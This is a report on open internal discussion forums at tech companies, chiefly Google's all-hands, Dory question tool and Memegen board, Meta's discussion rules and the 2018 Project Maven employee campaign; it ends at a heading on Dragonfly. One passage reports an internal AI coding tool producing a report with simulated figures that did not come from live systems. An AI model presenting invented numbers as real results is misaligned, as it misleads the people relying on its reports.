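# Open internal discussion forums at tech companies and their restriction

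## What open internal forums are and what they can do

An open internal forum is a company channel or meeting where any employee can read, post or ask a question, and where colleagues can see the exchange. Examples include company-wide question sessions, boards for jokes about management, mailing lists, internal social networks and public Slack channels. Google and Facebook made such forums a well-known part of their office culture, and employees used them to tease executives, ask about job cuts, argue about politics and war, and occasionally warn that a product might hurt someone. Both companies later restricted what employees may discuss there. AI companies hold much of their internal debate in Slack and in shared memos.

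Employees can use an open forum to raise a safety doubt, meaning a concern that a product, model, test or use could cause harm. They can also use a formal route, which is a channel with a named recipient, a procedure and usually a record, such as a compliance hotline. People who have worked in these companies disagree about how much the open forum adds to the formal routes.

### The kinds of forum

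At an all-hands, a meeting open to the whole company, leaders speak and usually take questions. Facebook held one every Friday with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Business Insider's *Facebook uses a poll to pick which questions Zuck answers*, staff could also add questions anonymously to a poll beforehand and vote on which mattered most. Lori Goler, the company's head of human resources, said this meant that only one person had to ask an uncomfortable question, and others could vote it to the top.

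Google's ranked question tool is called Dory, after the fish in *Finding Nemo*. According to its inventor (Google, 2008), Dory was created because audiences at technical talks had grown too large for the time allotted to questions, staff in distant offices struggled to take part, and nobody could be sure that people were asking the best questions.

Employees post captioned images on a meme board. *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud*, a 2024 New York Times article on WRAL, describes how Google employees used the company's board, Memegen, to post live commentary while executives spoke at the all-hands meeting.

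An enterprise social network is a social network for the staff of a single organisation. *Enterprise Social Media* (Leonardi, Huysman and Steinfield, 2013) identified two ways it differs from email and the telephone. Workers can see exchanges between colleagues that they took no part in, and the exchanges stay readable long afterwards. Microsoft sells one called Viva Engage. Facebook's was Workplace, which its parent company Meta also sold to other firms until it announced, in *Workplace is closing in 2026*, that it would end the product. iTnews' *Meta to shut Workplace app* reported that Meta would keep using it as its own message board.

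The other kinds are more familiar. A mailing list sends each message to every subscriber, a Slack channel is a running chat on one subject, and a shared document lets readers comment on a particular sentence or figure. The table shows how each forum is usually set up, though this varies by company.

| Forum | Who can read | Who can post | Do names show? | Who moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-hands | Everyone who attends | Whoever the chair calls on | Yes, for questions from the floor | The chair |
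| Ranked question tool | Everyone with access to the event | The same people, through questions, votes and comments | Depends on the tool | The event's organisers |
| Meme board | All employees | All employees | Yes, at Google as work user names | Internal moderators |
| Mailing list | Subscribers | Subscribers | Yes | The list's owner |
| Enterprise social network | All employees, at some firms contractors too | The same people | Yes, unless a host allows anonymous posts | Hosts and network administrators |
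| Open Slack channel | Every member of the workspace except guests | The same people, unless an administrator limits posting | Yes | Workspace owners and administrators |
| Shared document | Everyone to whom the author gives access | The same people, as comments | Yes | The author |

A company can change how open an internal forum is. Slack recommends public channels "whenever possible" because any member can find, join and search them, but it also lets a company convert a public channel to a private one, which people can enter only if a member adds them. Dummies notes that an owner or administrator can also restrict who posts in a public channel, so that other members can read it but not join the discussion. Companies also differ on whether to admit contractors. According to *Q&A Panel (All AMER speakers)*, a panel summary by SWOOP Analytics, which sells analytics for such networks, Siemens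 Energy and Nuveen let contractors onto the internal network, while Eli Lilly kept them out because the content can be sensitive.

Moderators can review posts before anyone else sees them. Google tells users on its Dory help page that organisers at some events review every question first and may refuse any that is off-topic, includes confidential information or breaks the content policy. Hosts in Viva Engage can do the same. Microsoft's *Ask Me Anything events in Viva Engage* also describes an option for anonymous posts, which the organisation cannot trace even for compliance purposes. However, anyone who reacts to or comments on an anonymous question does so under their own name unless the host has set up the event differently. In 2024 Google introduced an AI-based system to field questions for its all-hands meetings. Employees told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024, *Google now uses AI to moderate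 staff meetings*) that it gave leaders an easy way out.

### Four things a forum can do with a safety doubt

In an invented example, an engineer named Ines works at a company that is about to release a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. The chatbot answered 490 of 500 questions correctly in the launch test. Ines notices that some of the 500 questions appear word for word in the chatbot's training material, so it may have memorised those answers. She writes this up in an open channel.

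Before the post, perhaps only her own team knew about the doubt. Now the launch manager and the medical reviewer can read about it, and so can an engineer who joins next year and searches for the test's name. But people can still miss a post. Leonardi and colleagues warn that people facing too much information attend to only a small part of it, and WRAL reported that Memegen posts with many thumbs-down votes quickly dropped out of sight.

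In the replies, a colleague in another office counts the overlap and finds 300 repeated questions, all of which the chatbot got right. All 10 errors were therefore among the 200 new questions, an error rate of 5%. Someone from customer support adds that two trial clinics have complained about wrong doses. A third person points out that one of those complaints concerned an older version, which weakens the case a little. Each of them held a piece of the evidence, and the forum let them pool it even though nobody had known whom to ask for the other pieces. Leonardi and colleagues use the term "metaknowledge" for knowing what, and whom, other people in an organisation know, and they count it among the main things staff can learn from watching one another's conversations.

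Several of Ines's colleagues had already distrusted the test, but each thought nobody else did. When 200 people put a thumbs-up on her post, their doubt becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students have each heard privately that the instructor will be late. Each may think that only she knows. Once one student says it aloud, they learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the rest know, that the rest know that she knows, and so on without end.

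That change matters when people will act only if others do too. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe gives the example of a protest that each person would join only if enough others did. Sending everyone an invitation is not enough, because each person must also know that the others received it. Thomas (2014) tested the idea with a game. Participants could work alone for a certain profit, or try for a larger one that they would receive only if their partner also chose to work together. More of them tried for the larger profit when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told both, or when each partner learned separately. The game had two players and modest stakes, whereas a company may have thousands of employees who may fear for their jobs, and a thumbs-up is a vaguer signal than a loudspeaker announcement. Still, a forum probably gets people close enough to common knowledge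 to act on it. Much of this effect comes from the visible count, so it matters somewhat that Google planned, as WRAL reported in 2024, to remove the figures that showed employees how popular other people's memes had become.

Finally, a forum can put pressure on a decision. Someone turns Ines's post into a question for Thursday's all-hands, where it ranks first. The head of product now has to answer it in front of the staff or visibly decline to. He postpones the launch by two weeks and orders another test with new questions. But the 200 votes would have put just as much pressure on him if the colleague's count had found no overlap. Pressure depends on how many people share a doubt, and only pooling helps establish whether the doubt is correct.

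Any of the four can easily occur without the others. If Ines had written privately to the launch manager, only the manager would have seen the doubt. In a real example from Memegen, many people saw the problem. In May 2026 an employee posted a screenshot of output from Jetski, Google's internal AI coding tool, stating that the figures in a report were simulated and did not come from live systems. 404 Media reported that the post received more than 400 upvotes. The first reply was another joke. An upvote shows that a colleague recognises the problem or finds it funny, but it gives no detail about other times the tool invented numbers.

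### Safety doubts, grievances and politics

Most of what employees post has nothing to do with safety. A workplace grievance is about how the company treats its staff, including pay, layoffs, managers and workload. A political opinion is about how the world outside the company should be run. One way to tell these apart from safety concerns is by what would settle them. A better test would settle Ines's doubt, and a change in the employer's conduct would settle a grievance, but the company mostly cannot settle an argument about a war or an election.

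A single post often contains more than one of them. Another Memegen image from the same month, with more than 160 upvotes, contrasted a gleeful author of huge AI-written code changes with the haunted-looking colleague who has to review them. The joke is both a complaint about workload and an expression of doubt about whether anyone properly checks the code. The same people use the same channel for everything, and an event such as a military contract raises all three concerns at once: whether the system is reliable enough, whether staff agreed to such work, and whether the war is just.

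Rules about discussion therefore tend to restrict more than they are meant to. In December 2022 Meta introduced its Community Engagement Expectations (CEE), which Robison (2022) reported from screenshots in *Meta bans staff from discussing 'very disruptive' topics*. The rules barred employees from discussing topics such as vaccine efficacy and pending legislation unless their job required it. An engineer whose job doesn't involve discussing vaccines might notice that Facebook is promoting false claims about one. Her concern would be about the product, but she could hardly explain it without discussing the vaccine.

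Rules on civility have a similar reach. In January 2025, Meta staff were discussing the company's retreat from fact-checking, which some feared would spread misinformation. In the same discussion, they criticised Dana White, who had just joined the board. HR Brew (2025) relayed reports that Meta removed some comments, including some about White, and that a member of the employee relations team reminded staff that the company's civility rules, the CEE, did not allow "criticizing, or antagonizing" colleagues or directors.

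A grievance can also break such a rule. During a company-wide question session in 2023, an engineer at the software firm Atlassian posted a sarcastic message about its co-founder, who was defending a restructuring. Atlassian called the message a personal attack and dismissed her. A US labour judge ruled that it was "protected concerted activity", a legal term for employees acting together over their working conditions, and ordered her reinstatement, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian ordered to reinstate engineer sacked over Slack clash with leadership* (2026). The judge noted that Atlassian had produced no evidence of disciplining others who posted similar remarks that day. This protection applies more easily to grievances than to doubts about harm to customers.

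### Why companies restrict forums and why staff want them open

Private employers in the United States have wide freedom to restrict internal forums, since the First Amendment restrains only the government, as a law professor told Fortune. Employers most often cite distraction as their reason. In its August 2019 guidelines, Google objected to "disrupting the workday to have a raging debate over politics" (quoted in Morris, 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). Meta similarly cited focus in a 2022 memo.

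Harassment is another concern. A Google spokeswoman, quoted in HR Dive, justified the company's 2019 rules by citing "a year of increased incivility on our internal platforms" and said employees wanted clearer rules. Google's moderators later described coordinated down-voting on Memegen as a "bullying tactic". Meta banned discussion of abortion in 2019 to keep the company from becoming a "hostile work environment".

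Anything that every employee can read is easy to leak. In 2018 the right-wing site Breitbart published a video of an internal Google meeting. Business Insider connected the leak with Google's efforts to shed a reputation for political bias. It also reported that Google's 2019 guidelines came with a one-click way for staff to flag posts as inappropriate or confidential. Google warned staff in the guidelines that "your statements can be attributed to Google regardless of your intent" (quoted in Engadget, 2019).

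Lawyers worry about discovery, the process in American litigation that lets each side demand relevant documents, including chat messages, from the other. *Stray Slack message allegedly exposed IBM's plan to replace older workers* (Romero, 2026) covers one dispute of the kind that worries them. Microsoft advises leaders who answer leftover questions on Viva Engage to "be careful with what you put in writing" and to consider a review first. It gives no reason, though litigation is an obvious one.

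Employees cite preventing organised protest as a motive for restricting forums more often than companies admit to it. In 2018, Google's staff campaigned successfully against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A former employee who resigned over the project said that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that organising had become harder (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

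The case for openness starts with the companies' own documents. In its code of conduct, Google tells employees who think the company is falling short, "don't be silent". Even in its restrictive 2019 guidelines, it told staff they were "free to raise concerns and respectfully question and debate the company's activities", according to Personnel Today's *Google releases strict guidelines on employee communications*. But the next lines told them not to assume they had the full story and to avoid false or misleading statements about Google's products. Someone in Ines's position, with a suspicion and incomplete evidence, could read these guidelines as encouragement or as a warning.

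Employees also say that forums let people voice what they would otherwise keep to themselves. A former Google manager recalled colleagues posting on Memegen what they were "thinking, but embarrassed or afraid to say". Others value the board as a gauge of opinion. More than 8,000 employees liked a post predicting that the 2024 changes would kill the board and claiming that they were meant to.

Employees also want to know what their employer is doing. In September 2026, staff at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, complained that questions in Slack were going unanswered and that an anonymous internal forum had disappeared, according to *Automattic Employees Say They’re Being Kept in the Dark* (2026). A researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told Nolan that many colleagues had never heard of Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon, because nobody had announced it internally.

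## Google builds open internal forums, 1999 to 2017

By 1999, the year after its founding, Google was inviting every employee to a weekly meeting called TGIF, for "Thank Goodness It's Friday". *You Get the Leadership You Inspire* (Conn, Saucedo and colleagues, 2019), a teaching case from Stanford's business school, describes the hour-long meetings held when Eric Schmidt ran the company with its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The first 30 minutes covered the week's news, product launches and demonstrations of unreleased products. In the remaining 30, anyone could question the three of them about almost anything, from phone features to election results.

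Besides helping morale, the demonstrations at TGIF let employees object to a product before its public release, when it was still fairly easy to change.

The three leaders ran the meeting partly as a comedy act, with Page or Schmidt as the straight man and Brin taking ideas to absurd extremes. Schmidt argued that relaxed leaders give everyone else permission to relax, and that an executive who is the butt of a joke has to play along. Conn and colleagues add that jokes helped the three manage the risks of talking so openly to staff. A leader can also joke instead of answering, and a questioner with only one turn at the microphone has little chance to press for an answer.

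Google later moved TGIF to Thursday afternoons so that staff around the world could take part, as 9to5Google (2019) explained.

### How a question reached an executive

Google had more than 26,000 employees by 2011, and its meetings had time for only a few of their questions. A tool called Dory let employees choose which ones were answered. Taliver Heath, an engineer, built it in his "20% time", the day a week that Google let engineers spend on their own projects. By 2008, according to Google, its use had spread from technical talks to the weekly all-hands and to talks by political candidates and authors. Another engineer, Matt Cutts, wrote in *Google Moderator launches* that his team also used it to work out which questions mattered most.

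Google used Dory for its all-hands meetings until 2024. Employees could sign their questions or submit them anonymously, and colleagues could vote each one up or down, according to Gizmodo's *Google Cancels Meeting Intended to Address Anti-Diversity Memo*. Leaders usually took the top-voted questions, Fortune (2024) noted. Before the year-end meeting in 2021, an employee asked in Dory whether leaders planned to bring "candor, honesty, humility, and frankness" back to their answers or to continue "down a bureaucratic path". The question received 673 upvotes, Nordot reported. Sundar Pichai, by then the chief executive, answered it at the online meeting. Nordot also attributes to Pichai a remark that responses had become "increasingly more lawyer-like", though it reads more like the first half of the employee's question.

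Google and its parent company, Alphabet, already had more than 100,000 employees in 2019 (Kowitt, 2019, *Inside Google's Civil War*), so fewer than one in a hundred had voted for a question that the chief executive then answered in front of everyone. Voting also took very little effort, and many people who would never write a question will vote for someone else's. Google released a public version of Dory in 2008, and a commenter on Cutts's post counted 272 questions and 10,238 votes in one session with Google engineers, or about 38 votes per question.

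Votes are a poor guide to technical importance. If twelve people understand why a test is flawed and 2,000 are annoyed about parking, the parking question ranks higher. Duplicates make this worse because they split the votes of people who share a concern. One commenter on Cutts's post noticed many near-duplicates in the public version. Another, who spoke at conferences, liked that having a moderator read out the questions kept people from monopolising the speaker with follow-ups. That saves time, but someone with a safety concern may need the follow-up more than the first question, since an executive's answer can be accurate and still miss the point. Cutts told one sceptic that every question could stay visible even if the speaker answered only the popular ones, so a colleague who scrolled far enough might still see a low-ranked concern.

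### Memegen, mailing lists and open documents

In October 2010, engineers Colin McMillen and Jonathan Feinberg launched Memegen, the company's meme board. Schmidt and Jonathan Rosenberg praised it in their book *How Google Works* as a way to have fun while "commenting acerbically on the state of the company". Weinstein's *Eric Schmidt on Memegen and Google Culture* quotes the passage.

Because employees voted on the memes, the most popular ones formed a rough digest of company news. Fortune (2017) described the posts as jokes about current events and what was going on at Google. Someone back from a week's holiday could work out what had happened from the most popular posts. They also showed how the employees who made and voted on memes felt about the news. Fortune reported that most of the people posting had historically been white men, as were most of the people in the stock images, and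 that employees had started a campaign called Memegen(der) to add more varied images.

Someone leaked a batch of Memegen memes to BuzzFeed in 2012, and Search Engine Land's *SEARCH LOLZ* described most of them as favouring Google and making fun of rivals such as Facebook and Yahoo. A former employee, jefftk, writes in *Meme Dialects* that Google officially described Memegen only after that leak.

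Employees held longer arguments on mailing lists and on an internal version of Google+, the company's social network. Kowitt puts the number of internal boards and lists in the tens of thousands, on subjects from engineering to cats. Employees could question an executive there on any day, but the executive could easily decline to answer. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, 2020), the US agency that enforces labour law, described one such case. An engineer who believed that like-minded colleagues had suffered for their views on the internal Google+ pressed a vice president about company policy. The vice president deferred to human resources and added, "I choose to spend my time on other matters." The engineer then created a mailing list called "g+/freespeech".

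Google gave the engineer a written warning. According to the law firm LCW, the agency's staff concluded in 2016 that the warning was unlawful because the posts dealt with concerns shared by a group of employees. Google asked the staff to reconsider, and they took up the case again in 2018. Executives could less easily ignore a top-ranked question in Dory, because everyone at the meeting could see its rank.

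Employees could also check much of what leaders told them. *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019) describes a policy of letting workers open nearly any internal document. Laszlo Bock, then head of human resources, told the professional association SHRM that engineers got access to almost all of the company's code on their first day. According to *Work Rules! (Notes)*, a summary of Bock's book by a reader, bodhi-root, the intranet held product roadmaps, launch plans, status reports and the goals of every employee and team. In 2011 Susan Wojcicki, who ran Google's advertising products, wrote that all staff received the quarterly letter to the board and saw the same slides as the directors.

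This access may have been more useful than the question time for raising doubts about safety. Someone who can read the code and the launch plan can often check whether a worry is justified before raising it, and can support it with evidence.

### Why Google's leaders wanted openness

Bock's reasons started from trust. Under his rule, "default to open", employees should assume they can share information unless there is a good reason to restrict it. He told SHRM that good people make better decisions when they know what is going on, and that teams that share their work duplicate less effort. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he added that they also create better products. Wojcicki was more interested in invention, arguing that sharing everything gets people to discuss and reinterpret ideas, sometimes with unexpected results.

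Bock also thought openness improved manners. Business Insider's *How Google's culture of transparency helps it prevent 'backstabbing'* quotes a passage in which he says that anyone who wrote a nasty email about a colleague could expect someone to add that colleague to the thread.

Kowitt writes that Page and Brin set out to build a culture in which staff questioned authority. When they first sold shares to the public in 2004, they told investors that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. Paul Buchheit, the engineer usually credited with the motto "Don't be evil", told Kowitt that it was meant to make people pause and think about their work. He said that "any arbitrary employee was empowered to ask" whether a project met that standard.

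Buchheit's remark comes closest to a safety rationale. Bock and Wojcicki mostly talked about speed, quality and morale, in interviews, a management book and a marketing publication, where they had good reason to make Google look good. In Buchheit's account, any employee could ask whether a project was evil, but the leaders still decided whether to go ahead.

### Secrets and lawsuits

Openness had exceptions from the start. "We've always had confidential projects as a company," Pichai told one TGIF audience, according to a transcript that Kowitt obtained. He thought employees had been more likely to hear about them when the company was smaller. Google also removed what it legally had to withhold from the board report before sharing it with staff, according to SuperSummary's guide to *How Google Works*.

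Staff in turn had to keep what they heard inside the company. Business Insider's *Insiders say the press leaks during Google's all-hands meeting backfired* describes a long tradition of not repeating what people said at TGIF. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who often criticised Google internally, told Kowitt that a person who talked to the press without approval used to be "viewed as a pariah".

Litigation imposed another limit on internal discussion. On 16 September 2008 Bill Coughran, an engineering executive, and Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, emailed the staff about how to write at work. At the time, the US government was reviewing a deal between Google and Yahoo, and Google was fighting copyright, patent and trademark suits. Opposing lawyers had a lot of material to read. Walker later testified that Google had produced 13 times as many emails per employee as the average company, according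 to San Jose Inside's *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment*.

The email survives in *Business communications in a complicated world*, a reply by the engineer Matthew Drake (2008). Coughran and Walker asked staff to write carefully because opponents in court could obtain anything they wrote and take it out of context. They warned against writing anything "sarcastic, speculative, or not fully informed" and added, "don't comment before you have all the facts". The advice covered chats, wikis and shared documents as well as email.

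They also set Google's chat tool to "off the record" by default, so that it would stop saving conversations. Employees under a litigation hold, a legal instruction to preserve evidence, were supposed to keep relevant chats on the record. Drake objected within hours. He expected a "huge decrease" in his productivity because he used chat interchangeably with email and often searched old conversations for links and decisions.

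Coughran and Walker were mainly worried about amateur legal opinions, and they did not forbid criticism. But a safety doubt is nearly always speculative and not fully informed when someone first has it. In the invented example of the medicines chatbot, Ines wrote before she had all the facts, so her colleagues supplied the missing ones. If she had followed the 2008 advice closely, she might have waited, or mentioned her doubt in a chat that nobody could look up a month later.

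In later antitrust cases, government lawyers and a judge took a much harsher view of Google's advice to staff. Edelman (2025), in *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, quotes the US government calling the 2008 email "an early hallmark of Google's intent to deprive litigants of evidence". Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the case about Google's search business, wrote that the company had trained its employees "not to create 'bad' evidence". Edelman also reports that the chat tool kept deleting one-to-one chats by default even when employees had a duty to preserve them, so the exception for litigation holds seems to have been rather weak in practice.

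The government also attacked a later training programme called Communicate with Care, and the Department of Justice (2022) cited an October 2015 document from it. Google defended the programme as "legitimate guidance" on writing to the company's lawyers, according to the law firm Sidley (2022). Google kept giving employees similar advice, and in *Five Rules of Thumb* (2021) it asked them to assume that every document they wrote, including chats, would become public.

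### The Damore memo and the cancelled meeting

In June 2017 James Damore, a Google engineer, attended a company summit on diversity and soon afterwards wrote a memo objecting to Google's programmes, particularly those for women. He first sent it to the summit's organisers through their feedback form, which was close to a formal route. On 2 July he posted it in "coffeebeans", an internal discussion group about the diversity programmes, and he kept sharing it with colleagues until 3 August, according to the NLRB (2018). The ten-page memo argued that biological differences, more than bias, explained why there were so few women in the industry, and that Google's diversity efforts were themselves discriminatory. In this report's terms, it mixed workplace grievance with political opinion.

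On the first weekend of August, the memo spread through the company and to the press. *Read Google's Response to An Employee's Controversial Diversity Memo* (Rhodan, 2017) reported the reply that Danielle Brown, Google's new head of diversity, sent to staff. According to Know Your Meme, Brown wrote that she had never worked at a company with so many places for employees to express themselves, and listed TGIF, Memegen, the internal Google+ and thousands of discussion groups. Employees argued on the message boards and mailing lists, and revived the Memegen(der) campaign on Memegen.

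Google fired Damore on Monday 7 August. In *Note to employees from CEO Sundar Pichai*, Pichai told staff that much of the memo was "fair to debate", but that parts of it broke the code of conduct by "advancing harmful gender stereotypes". A lawyer at the NLRB later concluded that the memo's statements about biological differences were harmful and disruptive enough to lose the legal protection for collective action at work, according to Eidelson (2018), in *Google's firing of Damore in 'monoculture' case found legal*. Damore withdrew his NLRB complaint in January 2018, the month before that conclusion became public, and his lawyer focused on his lawsuit against Google instead.

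Pichai planned to discuss all this with the staff at a special all-hands on Thursday 10 August. Google's roughly 60,000 employees could post questions in Dory beforehand and vote on them, 9to5Google reported. Nakashima (2017), in *Google CEO Pichai cancels 'town hall' on gender dispute*, gives two questions from employees on opposite sides of the argument who both said they felt unwelcome. In a high-ranked question, one employee asked how to combat the perception, which the memo had encouraged, that minority employees were less qualified. Another, a self-described moderate conservative, wrote, "I am and have been scared to share my beliefs," and asked what leaders would do about it.

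Pichai cancelled the meeting about an hour before it was due to start. In a memo that BuzzFeed News' *Google Canceled Its Meeting About The "Anti-Diversity Memo" Because Employees Got Doxxed* printed in full, he wrote that the Dory questions had leaked, that some websites were naming employees, and that staff had written to him in fear for their safety. He promised to arrange several other forums where people could "feel comfortable to speak freely".

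Accounts differ on how widely the names in Dory had spread. A Google spokeswoman told Nakashima that people had leaked screenshots of questions with names attached, but that nobody had published the screenshots by late Thursday. BuzzFeed News found an account linked to the message board 4chan tweeting employees' names and Twitter handles, and a right-wing site listing the names and job titles of people who had allegedly argued for Damore's dismissal. At least some of the exposed employees may therefore have attracted attention through other internal discussions or their own public profiles rather than through Dory.

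Anonymous questions would have protected people in Dory, but much of what staff wrote on mailing lists and Google+ carried their names. The size of the audience made leaks hard to prevent. Even if only one employee in 10,000 was willing to pass a screenshot to a hostile website, a forum open to 60,000 people would include six such employees. The people most at risk often had the most to say about the subject. Nakashima describes a graphic of the Twitter profiles of gay, lesbian and transgender employees that circulated online and drew hundreds of negative comments.

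Damore's sympathisers passed internal comments by Fong-Jones and others to right-wing sites. Fong-Jones, a trans woman who had argued for Google's diversity efforts, told Kowitt that she and others then faced harassment and violent threats, and that management failed to stop the leaks despite their repeated pleas. She had earlier persuaded executives, through internal channels, to drop the rule that people must use their real names on Google+.

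This time she went outside Google, and in October 2017 she and other targeted employees met Coworker.org, a group that mostly helps low-wage workers organise. In January 2018 fifteen current and former employees described the harassment to *Wired*. They explained in an internal post that they would discuss working conditions with the press but still considered product information off limits. Some colleagues asked why they had made Google's internal problems public. Within months, *The New York Times* published an internal letter from employees fighting a Pentagon contract.

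## Google staff use the forums against Project Maven and Dragonfly, 2018

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. Military drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to pick out vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories, according to Conger and Cameron in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

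Google did not announce the deal. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, under an agreement that barred press releases without both sides' consent, according to emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, warned colleagues that the news would "eventually get out" and suggested that Google release it on its own terms.

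### How staff learned about Maven

Some employees objected from the start. One leader of the campaign against the contract, who uses the pseudonym Kim, told the writer Ben Tarnoff that at least a dozen teams knew about it by January 2018. Opponents from several parts of the company took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed them. Kim was not a neutral witness, but Kowitt also found that several senior engineers had raised concerns internally before most of the company had heard of Maven.

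After a couple of months without progress, the group described the project and its objections in a post on Google's internal social network. Other workers remembered an internal blog post by Liz Fong-Jones, according to a New York Times Magazine excerpt on the AI Now Institute's website, and Conger and Cameron's sources mentioned a mailing list. Whichever came first, the news spread through open forums. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that most staff outside the cloud division learned of the contract only in February 2018, five months after Google signed it. Conger and Cameron broke the story about a week after the mailing-list discussion, so many employees had already heard about Maven from colleagues.

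Greene replied to the group's post, insisting that Maven was for "non-offensive" purposes, and employees challenged her in the comments. Kim said that opponents had until then felt "out there on their own". The replies made the opposition common knowledge, which probably made it easier to sign a joint letter.

### The letter, the questions and the memes

The group then helped write an open letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract. The letter collected about 100 signatures on the first night and 1,000 within a day. At that day's all-hands meeting, Greene defended the contract and several employees attacked it. One woman, who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work, asked what voice employees had besides the question session. Brin answered that being able to ask the question was itself a voice that very few companies would allow.

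Kim thought Brin's answer was "tone deaf" and believed it helped the campaign. Another 500 or 600 people signed the letter that day, and 1,000 more the next. But the letter was already gaining about 1,000 signatures a day before Brin spoke, so his answer may have mattered less than Kim believed.

Employees then divided up the work. One group submitted questions about Maven to every all-hands and got colleagues to vote them up, so leaders had to keep answering. Another made Maven memes every day. Others tracked resignations, collected personal statements and compiled a timeline of Google's dealings with the Pentagon. Organisers used an announcement list to update everyone who had signed the letter.

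According to Kim, leaders used the memes as one measure of how much employees were talking about Maven. A source told The Intercept (2018) that Google's leak investigators, known as "stopleaks", also began monitoring the meme board that year.

Google's leaders responded by holding three two-hour meetings open to any employee, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. Kim described an hour in small groups followed by an hour of questions. Gizmodo (2018) reported that the sessions included speakers for and against Maven, who stressed how hard it was to write a policy on the ethical use of machine learning. An employee who had worked at Google for 13 years told the leaders that she no longer trusted them and asked why they had not consulted the staff.

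Some opponents thought that people, not algorithms, should do such sensitive and potentially lethal work. Others wanted Google to stop all military work, which is more a political objection than a doubt about safety. Kim's long account of the campaign covers trust, ethics and money, but never mentions how often the software misidentified objects. The forums showed how strong the opposition was, but there is little sign that employees used them to pool technical evidence about the system. Much of that evidence would have had to come from the project's own team.

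### What leaks and the press revealed about Maven

Employees learned most of what they knew about the money from reporters. Greene had told them the contract was worth only $9 million. On 12 April, Defense One, drawing on Pentagon officials, reported that Maven was a pilot for further work. Kim said the article also tied Maven to Google's bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion.

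The Intercept published the internal emails at the end of May. In one, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and wrote that, as the programme grew, spending "is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept read the larger figure as Google's expected revenue, though Black's wording could also refer to the Pentagon's total budget for the programme.

Kim thought these reports damaged the leaders as much as anything the campaigners did. On 8 June Greene admitted in an email to staff, seen by Bloomberg, that the $9 million figure was wrong. She wrote that in the past she would have corrected it sooner, but had held back because the correction would probably have leaked and started another "press cycle". Employees instead got a more accurate figure from leaks.

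The letter to Pichai also leaked. It had 3,100 signatures when *The New York Times* reported on it in early April, according to C4ISRNET's *Clash of cultures?*. It eventually gathered nearly 5,000, so most signers had joined before the *Times* story, although Gizmodo had already been covering Maven for a month. More than 700 academics later signed their own letter, The Intercept (2018) reported. Kim said the academics' letter had a "massive effect" because it gave the campaign the support of recognised experts, including Larry Page's former doctoral adviser.

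### Why Google gave up the contract

On 1 June 2018, Greene told the cloud division's weekly all-hands meeting, the "weather report", that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

Six days later Google published AI principles. It promised not to use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Nolan reported that Google removed this pledge in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons* quoted Pichai saying that work with the military would continue in many other areas. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that he did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

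Most of the activists saw this as a win, but Pichai played down their influence. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference later that year, adding that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. Bloomberg calculated that the 4,000 people who had signed by June made up roughly 5% of full-time staff. A company can ignore a share that small, which lends some support to Pichai's account.

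Fear of losing more engineers may have mattered more to Google than the number who had left. About a dozen of its roughly 80,000 employees resigned over Maven, but Google could not know how many would follow. A *New York Times* report carried by Business Standard said the company hoped to head off a rebellion.

Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates a customer's data on separate hardware and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. One source told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, then postponed the feature, while another said the engineers got its scope reduced. The nine raised their objections with their superiors without using a forum. But news of the refusal spread through the company, and current and former employees told Bloomberg that it was a catalyst for the larger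 protests.

Press coverage is another possible explanation. Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), and C4ISRNET's commentator argued that Google's employees had taken control of the public message. But this explanation is hard to separate from the forums, because the first press report described an internal discussion and the *Times* story was about a letter that had circulated internally. The news would probably have come out anyway, as Black expected, but perhaps later and without thousands of employees' names attached.

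The contract's small size only partly explains why Google gave it up. It was worth $15 million over 18 months, or about $10 million a year, and Google kept working on it until it expired. But the sales team valued Maven for what it might lead to. Black called the Pentagon's faster security certification of Google's cloud "priceless", and the company defended the contract for three months before deciding not to renew it.

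Google also kept pursuing the much larger JEDI contract until October, when it withdrew. Fortune (2018) reported that Google cited both its AI principles and the Pentagon's plan to award the whole contract to one company. Google had commercial reasons to withdraw as well, since it lacked a high-level security certificate that Amazon and Microsoft held.

The open post probably changed the outcome. Months of complaints through official channels had produced no visible result, but Google reversed itself within about four months of the news spreading internally. The post worked indirectly, by prompting pressure from reporters, academics and engineers whom Google wanted to keep.

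The campaigners also won less than they had wanted. In 2019 Google told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to an email obtained by The Intercept (2019).

### Dragonfly's reviewers are shut out

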